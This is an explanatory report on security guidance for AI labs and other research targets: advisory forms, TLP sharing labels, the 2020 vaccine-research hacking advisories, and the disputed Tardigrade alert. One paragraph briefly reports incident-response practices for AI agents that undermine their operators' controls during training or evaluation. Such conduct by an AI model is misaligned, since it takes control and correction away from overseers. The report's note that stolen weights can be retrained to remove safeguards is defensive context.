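# Shared defensive security guidance for AI labs and other high-value research targets

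## Who issues this guidance, who receives it, and how it is marked for sharing

Defensive security guidance is advice that government agencies, standards bodies and industry groups give to organisations to help them keep intruders out and detect those who get in. Much of it concerns research, because vaccine makers, university departments, young technology companies and frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability) hold results that foreign intelligence services want. Many of these organisations have no staff cleared to read their own government's intelligence on those services. Agencies therefore remove what they must keep secret and either publish the rest or share it with a limited group under rules about who else may see it.

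### Why research attracts state attackers

An intelligence service that copies a finished research result saves the years and money spent producing it. Research suits this kind of theft because it is information, so the owner keeps the original and may never notice the copying. Research organisations are also often built for collaboration. Their scientists host visitors, share data with colleagues abroad and move between institutes, and an intruder who has taken over one person's account can pass for a colleague working late.

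The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and intelligence networks, writes in *Super Intelligence Security Center* that adversaries are already using and testing tools against AI systems to gain a military and economic advantage. It gives no examples, so outside readers have to rely on the agency's word. An executive order published in the Federal Register on 5 June 2026 makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

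A frontier AI developer has two assets that a thief would most want. The first is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training starts with nearly random numbers and adjusts them over a vast body of examples, using a great deal of computing power, until the model's outputs are useful. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who copies them and has suitable chips and software can run the model.

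Nobody can recall model weights once they are stolen. A company can cancel a stolen password or close the account of a customer who misuses its model, because its own servers control access. A stolen copy of the weights runs on the thief's machines and has no need to contact the developer. The thief can duplicate it, give it to others, or retrain it to remove the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests. The stolen copy keeps working even if the developer changes its own weights. The loss shrinks only as newer models overtake the stolen one.

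Algorithmic insights are unpublished methods and know-how that make AI training better or cheaper, such as a change to the training procedure or the knowledge that a promising approach fails at large scale. They are harder to contain than weights. A large model's weight files are so big that a developer can watch for large transfers out of its network, or cap them. An insight may fit in a chat message, and an employee who changes jobs takes it along without copying anything. It applies to the next model as well as the current one.

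### Issuers and recipients

The usual American issuers are NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CISA helps civilian agencies and operators of essential services defend their networks. NIST writes technical standards but cannot force companies to follow them. Britain and its intelligence allies have similar agencies. Research institutes such as RAND also write guidance, and RAND has graded the attackers a developer may face by capability.

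NSA and NIST each have a center for AI. NSA's center works with industry, academia and other agencies, but its stated mission concerns national security systems and the defence industry, so a laboratory without defence contracts is involved mainly as a partner. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes its center as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. NIST's center works through voluntary agreements and standards.

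Both centers have new names. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued the same day, confirms that the order is meant to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, in the Hindustan Times, reproduces the full text. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They do not have to change older regulations, contracts or historical documents. For now, the meaning is the same, because the order defines SI as whatever the existing federal statute covers under "artificial intelligence". The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

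NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST's center was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). It is now CAISSI, but NIST still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI. A search for either center's publications has to include the old name.

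The recipients are mostly the people who run an organisation's networks. Some documents are written for directors, who decide what to spend on security, and others for scientists, who are the people that would open a fake conference invitation.

### The forms that guidance takes

A cybersecurity advisory is a dated public document on a specific threat. Several agencies usually write it together after investigating real intrusions, and they typically describe the attackers' methods, the signs of an intrusion and the countermeasures. In August 2026, for instance, NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe a family of Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. The attackers had disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).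 The agencies advised operators to patch the devices, take them off the internet where possible, tighten access and watch for suspicious activity.

A cybersecurity information sheet sets out good practice that is not tied to one attacker or incident. Soon after the Siemens advisory, NSA issued one called *Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene*. Its main advice is to keep an inventory of everything on the network, require a second proof of identity at login, install security updates, divide the network into segments and monitor it continuously. NSA added that these practices do not cover every route of attack. ExecutiveGov points out that much of the advice overlaps with the advisory's. However, a laboratory can use an advisory to check whether the attackers it describes have already been inside its network, while an information sheet only helps it judge how easily someone could get in.

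Specific documents differ from general ones by including two kinds of technical content, indicators of compromise and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). An indicator of compromise is a trace that suggests an intrusion, such as a network address the attackers used or the fingerprint of a malicious file (a short code computed from the file's contents). Defenders can load indicators into their monitoring tools and search months of records within hours. But an attacker can rent a new address or change one byte of the file, and the old indicator no longer matches. TTPs describe how an attacker habitually works, such as whom it approaches, how it gets its first login, and which tools it uses to move between machines. These habits change more slowly, and they matter more against intruders who "live off the land", meaning they use legitimate software already on the network and so leave no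 malicious file to fingerprint.

A control list allows a laboratory to measure its own security or a customer to demand evidence of it. Each control is one specific safeguard, technical or organisational, that an organisation can implement and an auditor can check. Standards bodies and research institutes write most of these lists. A playbook is narrower and sets out the order of steps for one kind of event, including who disconnects the machine, who preserves the evidence, who telephones the authorities and who may decide to stop work. Agencies publish templates, and each organisation has to fill in its own names and thresholds.

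The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 fall somewhere between these two forms, because they are a checklist arranged in the order of a playbook. They concern AI agents that undermine their operators' controls, without being instructed to, during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists the five phases into which the agencies grouped the practices: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

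Private briefings are the least visible form of guidance. Agency officers or a company's own investigators tell a few people in person about a threat directed at them, often while an investigation is still running. The information is current and specific, but may be useless a month later. Briefings leave few written records, so outsiders can't easily judge how often they happen or how much they help.

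### What an ISAC does

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body through which organizations in one sector exchange threat information. Members report what they have seen, analysts remove details that would identify the reporting member, and the center warns the other members. It also passes on government documents and explains what they mean for the sector.

WaterISAC, which serves American water utilities, has adapted AI security guidance for its members. On 8 September 2026 NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory on distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Two days later WaterISAC circulated its *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), with a summary and an analyst's note. The analyst told members that the countermeasures were for AI developers and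 lay outside a utility's usual concerns, but suggested that utilities ask their AI vendors how they detect account abuse and data extraction.

The federal government has proposed a center of the same type for AI. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would have the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director lead an AI-ISAC. Its stated task would be to share AI-related threat information across critical infrastructure sectors, which is broader than protecting AI developers' own secrets.

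### The Traffic Light Protocol

Guidance that is not fully public needs a mark showing how widely recipients may share it. Organisations classify their own documents by different and possibly incompatible standards (Kopriva, 2022, *TLP 2.0 is here*), which slows the exchange of sensitive information with outsiders. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) addresses this with a few colour labels that everyone reads the same way. A British government body devised it in 1999. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of cyber incident response teams, took charge of standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. FIRST released version 2.0 in August 2022, and CISA adopted it that November (CISA, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*).

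FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* recognises four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

Recipients of TLP:RED information may not share it with anyone else, including colleagues. If they receive it in a meeting, they may not share it with anyone who was not there. A source may choose RED when people cannot act on the information without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved.

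TLP:AMBER lets recipients share information with people in their own organisation and its clients who need it to protect themselves. It suits information that requires others' help to act on but would do harm if it spread beyond the organisations concerned.

TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the recipient's organisation, still on a need-to-know basis. A source that wants to exclude the organisation's clients has to write the full label, because plain TLP:AMBER allows sharing with them.

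Recipients of TLP:GREEN information may share it with peers and partner organisations in their community, but not through publicly accessible channels. A community is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust. If the source does not specify the community, recipients should assume it is the cybersecurity or defence community.

Information marked TLP:CLEAR can be shared without limit, subject to ordinary copyright. Sources may use the label when they foresee little or no risk of misuse. Older documents still carry TLP:WHITE, the equivalent label in version 1.0.

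These limits depend heavily on who receives the document. FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, and for a team with national responsibilities the term also covers its stakeholders and constituents. An AMBER note to one university therefore reaches a few people on campus, while the same note to a national response team may reach a great many bodies that need it. "Organisation" can also cover all the members of an information sharing body. A small laboratory that pays a contractor to monitor its network is the contractor's client, but the contractor is not a client of the laboratory. On a literal reading, the laboratory should therefore ask the source before it forwards an AMBER note to the contractor, even though the contractor would be the one to act on it.

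A recipient who needs to share more widely than the label permits can always ask, but must get explicit permission from the source. The source may also add restrictions, which recipients must respect. The label goes in the header and footer of every page of a document, or directly before the information in a message. FIRST also makes the source responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the rules, which matters when the recipients are biologists who have never seen a TLP label.

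TLP is a convention between sender and recipient and does not have the force of law. FIRST states that it "is not a formal classification scheme". Government classification rests on law or official regulations, which require a clearance to see the material, set rules for storing and transmitting it, and can make disclosure a crime. TLP has no clearances and no rules on handling or encryption. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), confines it to information that is sensitive but unclassified, so marking a secret document AMBER does not make it shareable.

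A confidentiality contract sets out what the parties must keep confidential, and usually for how long, and a party that signs it can be sued for a breach. A TLP label needs no signature, and the likely penalty for ignoring it is that sources stop sending information. Organisations can make the labels binding by requiring compliance with TLP in a contract or membership agreement. FIRST states that TLP does not affect freedom of information rules, so a state university that receives a request for an AMBER note would need a ground in the statute for withholding it.

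### An invented example

In this invented case, a laboratory called Northmere trains AI models for drug discovery. Intruders send one of its researchers a false invitation to speak at a real conference, capture her login session, and use the laboratory's own remote-administration software to reach its file store. They copy notes on an unpublished training method. They also try to copy the model weights but fail because the network caps large outbound transfers. The national cyber agency, which has been watching a server the intruders rent, telephones Northmere's director.

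The next morning agency officers meet the director, the head of security and a network engineer under TLP:RED. They agree to leave the intruders' access open for two more days, under observation, to find every machine the intruders have reached. The engineer has to attend because he will carry out the plan, and nobody could tell him about it afterwards without first getting permission. The officers don't discuss how the agency found the server, because that is classified and a RED label doesn't give anyone a clearance.

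A week later, the engineer has shut the intruders out, and the agency wants to warn nine similar laboratories. Much of what it knows came from Northmere in a TLP:RED meeting, so it first asks Northmere to approve the wording. It then sends the warning as TLP:AMBER. The warning tells the nine security teams what to search for but leaves out whose notes the intruders took, because the teams don't need to know that to search. Two months later, the agency publishes a TLP:CLEAR advisory for any organisation that does research.

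| Detail | RED briefing | AMBER note to peers | CLEAR advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Northmere | "A laboratory that trains AI models" | "Research organisations" |
| Researcher | Her name and account | Omitted | Omitted |
| Losses | Training notes taken, weights attempted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Plan to observe the intruders | Discussed in full | Omitted | Omitted |
| False invitation | Full text | Full text, with the conference's name | Description of the method |
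| Server addresses | All known addresses | Three addresses to search for | Omitted |
| Fingerprint of the session-stealing program | Included | Included | Included |
| Use of remote-administration software | Product and machines affected | Product and how to search for misuse | General description of the technique |
| Countermeasures | Repairs at Northmere | Short list, including the transfer cap | Full list, with explanations |

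The agency leaves out the researcher's name because it would help no other laboratory, and the list of losses because it could help a competitor. It removes the server addresses last, because by the time of the public advisory the intruders have abandoned them and the hosting company has let them to other customers, whom readers would block needlessly. It removes the conference's name to spare the organisers, who did nothing wrong. It expands the countermeasures because a public reader may have no security staff to fill in the gaps. To reach university security offices earlier, the agency could have sent a TLP:GREEN version through an ISAC, with the method and the fingerprint but without the addresses. Members could have forwarded it to their peers as long as nobody posted it on a public website.

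## Vaccine and biomanufacturing research, 2020 to 2021

During the Covid-19 pandemic, government agencies twice publicly warned vaccine researchers about state-backed hackers. Thousands of volunteers also pooled what they knew about pandemic-themed attacks. In November 2021 a new ISAC for the biology industry issued an alert, and outside analysts disputed its central technical claim within about a day.

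### The FBI and CISA notice of May 2020

On 13 May 2020 the FBI and CISA warned in a short notice, *People's Republic of China (PRC) Targeting of COVID-19 Research Organizations*, that hackers linked to China were trying to steal American research on Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. The FBI was already investigating break-ins, and the agencies said the attackers wanted intellectual property and public health data from both networks and staff. They also blamed "non-traditional collectors", American officials' term for people, such as students or visiting researchers, who gather information for a state without being intelligence officers.

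The agencies advised organisations to expect more attacks once the press links them to Covid-19 research. Organisations should also install security updates, starting with those for known flaws in internet-connected systems, and scan their web applications for unauthorised access or changes. They should require a second proof of identity at login and suspend users whose activity looks unusual. Only the warning about press coverage is specific to the pandemic, and it is useful because a university that announces a promising trial also alerts foreign intelligence services to its research.

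The notice contains no indicators of compromise, names no malware and does not explain how the attackers got in, so it gave laboratories nothing specific to search for on their networks. The agencies promised more technical details within days, according to HSToday's *FBI, CISA Warn of ‘Targeting and Compromise’ of COVID-19 Research*. The warning spread quickly, partly because it contained nothing sensitive. Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, sent it out the same day as a bulletin marked TLP:WHITE, then the label for unrestricted information (Health-ISAC's *People’s Republic of China Targeting COVID-19 Research Organizations* (2020)).

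The FBI and CISA wrote in a notice that CISA was providing services and information to private companies with a critical role in Covid-19 research and response. One service was vulnerability scanning, in which CISA checks an organisation's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses and reports what it finds. Victims could also contact their local FBI office. The agencies did not say which vaccine developers accepted help or what the scans found. They had good reason not to, since a list of the companies CISA helped would also show attackers which ones it had not. The notice is therefore evidence that CISA offered private help, but not of how much difference the help made.

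### The APT29 advisory of July 2020

Two months later, on 16 July 2020, British, Canadian and American agencies published a much more detailed advisory on a different attacker, APT29, a hacking group also known as Cozy Bear or the Dukes. "APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled attacker, often a state, that stays inside its victims' networks for a long time. The advisory's lead authors were Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, and Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects government networks.

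#### Attribution

NCSC's *Advisory* (2020) states that APT29 is "almost certainly" part of the Russian intelligence services. The agencies judged it "highly likely" that the group attacked vaccine developers to steal information about vaccine development and testing. British intelligence assessments use these phrases for ranges of probability. IPWatchdog, a news site on intellectual property, reported that a press release from the time put "almost certain" at 95% or more. "Highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90% on the same scale. The agencies were therefore more confident about the attackers' identity than their motive, which is reasonable because analysts can track a group's tools and habits for years but usually have to infer its purpose from its choice of victims.

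The four agencies did not all endorse the same parts of the report. The NSA agreed with its attribution to Russia and its details, while CISA endorsed only the technical detail and the advice on countermeasures, which fits its defensive role. CSE (2020) and the NCSC's press release, reprinted in WiredGov's *UK and allies expose Russian attacks on coronavirus vaccine development*, blurred this distinction by listing CISA among the partners supporting the assessment. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought that CISA endorsed the attribution to Russia.

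#### Methods and malware

UCLA's IT security office told its researchers that the attackers first scanned their targets' internet addresses for software with known flaws. They then used recently published exploits, which are ready-made ways to attack a flaw. They also sent spearphishing emails, fake messages written for a particular recipient. The law firm Alston & Bird told its clients that once inside, the attackers looked for genuine login details that would let them return, and in some cases installed malware of their own. The agencies listed some of the exploits but said the list was incomplete. A small laboratory without time to install every update could still use the list to decide which to install first.

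The agencies named two malicious programs, WellMess and WellMail, that nobody had publicly linked to APT29 before. Security researchers had known of WellMess since 2018, when it was used in attacks on Windows and Linux servers, but had not tied it to any group (Cybersecurity Help's *APT29 still actively serving WellMess malware used in cyberespionage campaign*). A laboratory that had removed WellMess from a server before the advisory now had reason to investigate that infection again. WellMail runs commands on an infected machine and sends the results to a server whose address is built into the program, according to BleepingComputer. The advisory also described SoreFang, a malicious Windows program. CISA published a separate technical report on each of the three programs, covering 36 samples in all, according to *CISA and NCSC Advisory for APT 29* by Fortinet's FortiGuard Labs.

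#### Indicators and detection rules

One of the indicators came from a small mistake by the attackers. WellMess and WellMail encrypted their traffic with digital certificates, the files that computers use to identify themselves at the start of a secure connection. Software normally computes a certificate's identifier from its key, so the identifier looks random, but the attackers' certificates all had the identifier 0102030406. BleepingComputer reported that defenders could search for that value in their own records and that analysts could use it to find more of the attackers' servers and malware.

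The agencies also supplied detection rules, each describing a pattern inside a malicious file. Scanning software checks every file on a machine for the pattern. Unlike a fingerprint, a rule still works on an altered copy of the file, as long as the pattern remains.

#### Countermeasures

As countermeasures, the agencies told organisations to keep software up to date, require a second proof of identity at login, make it easy for staff to report suspicious emails, collect the records needed to investigate an intrusion, and stop intruders moving from one machine to another. Most of this advice would have suited any organisation facing any attacker. The indicators were more useful to a vaccine developer because they helped it search its network.

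#### What the agencies held back

The agencies did not name the victims, saying only that APT29 had attacked "various organisations" in the three countries. They did not say how they knew that the group belonged to Russian intelligence, or list what it had stolen. An intelligence agency that explains how it identified a group helps the group hide better next time. Companies that expect to see their names in an advisory are less likely to report an intrusion.

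These omissions make little difference to defenders, because a search for WellMess works the same way whoever wrote the malware. They matter more to outside analysts, who could test the indicators against real network records but had to take the Russian connection on trust. The attribution was meant to get the attention of people who decide on budgets. Anne Neuberger, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, told ABC News that the report would encourage everyone to "take this threat seriously".

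Officials gave only a rough idea of the damage. They suggested the attacks had not been very successful, and the NSA said the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine rather than sabotage anyone else's, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*.

FCW's *U.S., U.K., Canada warn that Russian intelligence targeting COVID vaccine data* (2020) reported that the agencies expected APT29 to keep attacking vaccine research. The following year, Cybersecurity Help reported that the group was still using WellMess, so publication of the advisory had not forced it to abandon the malware. Rules for detecting WellMess therefore stayed useful for longer than they might have, but the group evidently still expected to find networks where nobody was using them. Neither report shows whether any vaccine developer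 caught an intruder because of the advisory.

### What open sharing added: the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition

Warnings in 2020 also came from outside government. On 19 March, about a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos opened a Slack chat group for anyone who wanted to share information about pandemic-related attacks. The group became the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had 1,500 members after a week and more than 4,000 after three months, including people from security companies, healthcare providers, banks and law enforcement. The group's discussions were TLP:GREEN, but from 29 March it also published a free blocklist of malicious web domains, which organisations could load into their own systems to stop staff from reaching those sites. By May, more than 60,000 internet addresses were downloading the list.

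Security companies usually sell this sort of information or trade it. Studies have repeatedly found little overlap between sources, so even a customer who pays a lot sees only some of the threats. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) used the coalition to test whether pooling the information and sharing it for free would help. They joined openly as researchers and downloaded the blocklist from 31 March to 1 July 2020, every five minutes for most of that time.

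For each domain, they compared the date it appeared on the list with the date anyone else acted against it. They looked at whether the company that sold the domain name, or the registry that runs its ending (such as .com), had disabled it. They also looked at whether Google Safe Browsing, a service that the major browsers check before opening a page, had marked it as dangerous.

| | All domains on the blocklist | Domains with a pandemic keyword |
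|---|---|---|
| Number | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Others acted before the coalition listed it | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Others acted later or not at all | 41.6% | 74.9% |

The coalition was most useful on the pandemic, the subject it was founded for, but pandemic-related domains made up only 2.6% of its list. Bouwman and colleagues searched the list for 370 pandemic-related keywords in 15 languages and found them in fewer domains than the word "whatsapp" alone. Three quarters of 1,229 is about 920 domains, which is few for a group of 4,000 members. The keyword count misses some pandemic scams, since a fake vaccine shop can have a neutral domain name.

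The researchers traced the drift to the way the coalition checked submissions. Volunteers reviewed each one by hand until April, when the coalition automated the work with VirusTotal, a service that shows how dozens of security products rate a file or web address. If ten or more products called a domain malicious, it went on the list. A volunteer was supposed to review domains flagged by four to nine products, and the coalition dropped those flagged by fewer than four. Of the 84 VirusTotal products that scanned domains, only about two dozen recognised even a twentieth of the domains on the list, so nearly half of the useful products already had to flag a domain before the coalition would list it automatically.

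New scam sites fail that test because they are new. Before the coalition switched to automatic checking, up to 73% of its list, which was then much shorter, concerned the pandemic. Afterwards the share never rose above 3.6%. Members' own submissions were affected most, and only about 5% of the domains they sent through the main sharing platform reached the list. Of the 738 people with access to that platform, 47 contributed, and ten of those made 90% of the contributions. Most of the list came from security companies.

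The strict threshold kept mistakes down. The researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their appearance on the list and judged only three to be legitimate, although most of the 250 were already offline. They did the same with a pandemic blocklist from the company DomainTools. That list caught three times as much pandemic-related abuse, but 13% of the sites they visited were legitimate, including a Wuhan supplier of welding equipment. A hospital that relies on such a list may block one of its own suppliers.

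The 41.6% figure probably overstates what a well-protected organisation gained. The study counted disabled domains and browser warnings as existing protection, but not the security products on VirusTotal. Ten of those products had flagged nearly every domain on the list, so their customers were presumably already protected. A laboratory with no such product stood to gain much more. Quad9, a free service that looks up web addresses and blocks dangerous ones, provides some direct evidence of this. Although it drew on at least 18 sources, at one point before it added the coalition's list in May 2020 it was blocking only 30% of the listed domains. Afterwards it blocked almost all of them.

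The study provides much less evidence about state attackers. Most of the list was ordinary phishing, which criminals send to as many people as possible, so many defenders see the same domain. APT29 chose its targets and used malware that few people came across. The coalition had also planned lists of network addresses and file fingerprints, the indicators that help most against such a group, but both lists stayed empty. Bouwman and colleagues add that the coalition's greatest value may have been the contacts its members made, which the study did not measure.

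### The Tardigrade alert

The coalition's checks were so strict that it often listed only what others already knew. The Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (BIO-ISAC), a non-profit founded in 2021 for companies and laboratories that work with biology, had the opposite problem. On 22 November 2021 it announced that a skilled attacker was spreading malware called Tardigrade among companies that make vaccines and biological drugs.

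#### What BIO-ISAC claimed

BIO-ISAC's *Tardigrade* (2021) describes malware found at two facilities, which it does not name. The first, a large biomanufacturing facility, was attacked in spring 2021. Investigators there found a loader, a small program that gets into a machine and then fetches other malware. The same loader turned up at the second facility in October. BIO-ISAC told manufacturers and their partners to assume that they were targets.

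BleepingComputer summarised the more detailed technical claims about the malware in *Hackers Target Biomanufacturing with Stealthy Tardigrade Malware*. BIO-ISAC considered Tardigrade a custom version of SmokeLoader, a well-known loader, and said that it arrived through phishing emails or infected USB sticks. It was supposedly metamorphic, meaning that it could rewrite its own code, leaving no constant signature to search for. According to the security company Claroty, an analyst at BioBright, a BIO-ISAC member company, said she had tested the malware dozens of times and that it had compiled differently each time. Older versions of SmokeLoader depended heavily on outside instructions, but Tardigrade could allegedly keep spreading and choose files to modify even after losing contact with its operators.

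BIO-ISAC concluded that the attackers' aim was espionage and possibly disruption. The attackers had left ransom notes at the first facility, but BioBright thought they showed no serious interest in being paid and had probably used the ransomware as cover. BIO-ISAC did not say who the attackers were.

BIO-ISAC published its alert before finishing its analysis. It said it did so in the public interest, because the malware was advanced and still spreading. Ed Chung, BioBright's chief medical officer, said the group wanted to speed up disclosure because the threat was active, though "we're still learning more about this as time goes on," SC Media reported.

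#### Who disputed the claims, and on what evidence

BIO-ISAC had linked to a sample of the malware on VirusTotal, a file called intserrs644.dll. Vitali Kremez of the security company Advanced Intel examined the file and told BleepingComputer that it had nothing to do with SmokeLoader. He identified it as a beacon from Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that security testers use to imitate attackers and that real attackers often use too. A beacon sits on the victim's machine and contacts its operator for instructions. This beacon was disguised with a crypter, a tool that wraps a program in scrambled code to get it past antivirus software. Kremez said the crypter belonged to Conti, a criminal ransomware gang. Other researchers, whom BleepingComputer did not name, agreed.

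If Kremez was right, a crypter might account for some of the changes that BioBright took for self-rewriting code, because it can give the same program a new fingerprint each time someone wraps it. The use of a ransomware gang's tool also suggests that the attackers may have meant their ransom notes seriously, but criminals sell and steal each other's tools, and a spy could use one as a disguise.

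Kremez's evidence concerns one file and does not rule out that the investigators found something more unusual at the two facilities, then linked to the wrong sample or to a second program that the loader had fetched. BIO-ISAC could have settled this by publishing another sample.

#### How BIO-ISAC replied

BleepingComputer sent BIO-ISAC and BioBright questions about the sample, but neither had answered when the site updated its article on 23 November. BioBright did send two corrections, neither of which addressed the sample. It said that the malware's name was "Tartigrade", although BIO-ISAC's own announcement spells it "Tardigrade". It also said that this attacker had not carried out the attacks shown on a timeline in the report. Readers could easily have taken that timeline for a record of the campaign.

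A week later Cyclonis' *Tardigrade Malware Used in Attacks Against Vaccine Manufacturers* (2021), on a software vendor's blog, reported that several sources had confirmed that the malware resembled SmokeLoader more closely than Cobalt Strike. It did not name the sources or describe their evidence. Kremez's account of what the published file was is better supported, because he published his analysis under his name and anyone with the file could repeat it.

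#### Speed against verification

BIO-ISAC had good reason to publish early. An alert is of little use once the attackers have finished, and this one's advice did not depend on identifying the malware correctly. The advice would also help against a ransomware gang as much as against a spy. BIO-ISAC told companies to review how they divided their networks, identify their most critical assets, keep and test offline backups, and use antivirus software that watches for suspicious behaviour. It also told them to ask how long replacement parts for critical equipment would take to arrive, which a general cybersecurity agency might not have thought of.

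The mistake, if it was one, could have done other harm. A security team that searched its network for SmokeLoader could have missed Cobalt Strike. A team that believed it was dealing with a patient spy might have chosen to watch the intruders for a while, which would have given a ransomware gang time to encrypt the team's files.

However, BIO-ISAC could have issued a warning that was both fast and checked. It published about half a year after the first attack and several weeks after the second, and outside analysts then needed roughly a day to challenge its identification of the file. Showing the sample in confidence to two or three malware specialists beforehand would have delayed publication very little. Alternatively, BIO-ISAC could have published the sample and the defensive advice at once and called the rest provisional. The APT29 advisory had done something similar. It gave a level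 of confidence for each judgment, and CISA endorsed only the technical parts.

An outside check would have been especially valuable because BIO-ISAC was so close to its main source, BioBright. BioBright had helped respond to the first attack, according to pharmaphorum's *Biomanufacturing facilities facing persistent malware attack*. Its founder, Charles Fracchia, sat on BIO-ISAC's board and was a vice president at the software company Dotmatics (Dotmatics' *BIO-ISAC Releases Advisory to Biomanufacturers*). Nothing suggests bad faith, and the members with the most expertise will often run a young sector body. But the people who found the malware were not well placed to judge whether their own findings were wrong.

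BIO-ISAC deserves credit for publishing the sample, which brought the dispute to light. Readers of the APT29 advisory had no comparable way to test the claim that the group worked for Russia.

The alert spread faster than the doubts about it. On 23 November the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, passed BIO-ISAC's claims on to the whole health sector in a one-page notice marked TLP:WHITE (HC3's *BIO-ISAC Tardigrade Amplify Alert* (2021)). The notice attributes the claims to BIO-ISAC's researchers but does not mention that anyone disagreed with them, although it lists BleepingComputer's article as a reference. A week later the American Hospital Association told its members about the notice. BleepingComputer had been reporting the dispute for days by then, but the association's cybersecurity adviser still described Tardigrade as a sophisticated attack that used ransomware as a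 diversion for stealing biotechnology (AHA (2021)).

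## British and Five Eyes advice to universities and technology start-ups

The APT29 advisory mainly helped people who could search a network. But a foreign state can also get research without breaking into anything, by funding a project, sending a visiting scientist or buying part of a company. Professors and company founders decide whether to accept such offers, and most have no security training. Britain has two public campaigns for them, Trusted Research for universities and Secure Innovation for technology start-ups. Both come from the NCSC and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the arm of the domestic intelligence agency MI5 that advises organisations on physical and personnel security.

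### Trusted Research

The NCSC and the predecessor of NPSA wrote Trusted Research in 2019 in consultation with universities, according to the University of Bath's *Trusted Research Guidance*. Trusted Research is for researchers, university staff and funding organisations. NPSA has added separate guides for university leaders and for companies that work with universities.

The agencies mainly want academics to find out who a partner is before agreeing to work together. Academics should ask who funds the partner, whether it has ties to a foreign military or government, and what else it could do with the results. They should keep sensitive projects separate from work that visitors and other partners can access, in the building and on the network. They also need to check whether export control law applies and think about what they carry and discuss when they travel.

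Universities turn this guidance into their own procedures. Northeastern University London's *Trusted Research and Knowledge Exchange* (2025) gives staff a short list of questions about a prospective partner, covering conflicts of interest, the legal system of the partner's country, and who employs or funds a visiting academic. Anyone unsure of an answer contacts the research office. The University of Glasgow's *Trusted Research* page names a board-level owner and an academic lead, so a researcher with doubts knows whom to ask.

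Companies need different advice because they often want to keep secret what academics want to publish. NPSA's *Trusted Research Guidance for Industry* explains that academics publish to build their reputations and have their work reviewed, and that a university may have to show a public benefit. A company that brings a secret into a joint project should therefore agree beforehand on what the academics may publish.

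### Secure Innovation

Secure Innovation began in May 2021 as guidance for founders and chief executives, and the NCSC promoted it as "simple, low cost and pragmatic". The agencies updated it in October 2023, on the day the heads of the Five Eyes domestic intelligence agencies first appeared together in public. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence. According to MI5's *Five Eyes launch drive to secure innovation* (2023), the five heads met at Stanford University and announced five principles for businesses. A company should know the threats it faces and secure its business environment, products, partnerships and growth.

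In October 2024 the five countries jointly launched Secure Innovation. Each wrote its own guidance from the shared principles, according to *Secure innovation* by NZSIS, New Zealand's domestic intelligence agency. Canada also addressed researchers and investors, according to the Government of Canada's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024). The American announcement, ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024), is now on an archived website, but this does not by itself mean that the US has withdrawn the advice.

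The British version includes a Quick Start Guide for founders who know little about security. *New guidance to drive secure innovation in the UK* describes its three steps: appointing a security lead, identifying key assets and assessing the risks to them. The founder records the results in a risk register, which lists threats and existing protections. The full guidance also covers investments, supply chains, travel, IT networks and cloud computing.

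Investment matters because a founder who is short of money can legally sign away technology, a loss that better network security would not prevent. The Independent's *MI5 warns of sharp rise in foreign states trying to steal secrets* describes Smith's Harlow, a British engineering firm that went into administration in 2020. It had made a deal with a Chinese company, which abandoned the partnership once Smith's Harlow had shared vital technology.

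### An invented spin-out with a foreign offer

In this invented case, three researchers at a British university set up a company, Calder Alloys, which trains AI models to predict how new metals will behave. Two of them leave the university to run it. An overseas fund offers £4 million for 30% of the company. It also proposes a joint laboratory with a university in its own country, where Calder's staff would work beside four researchers paid by the fund.

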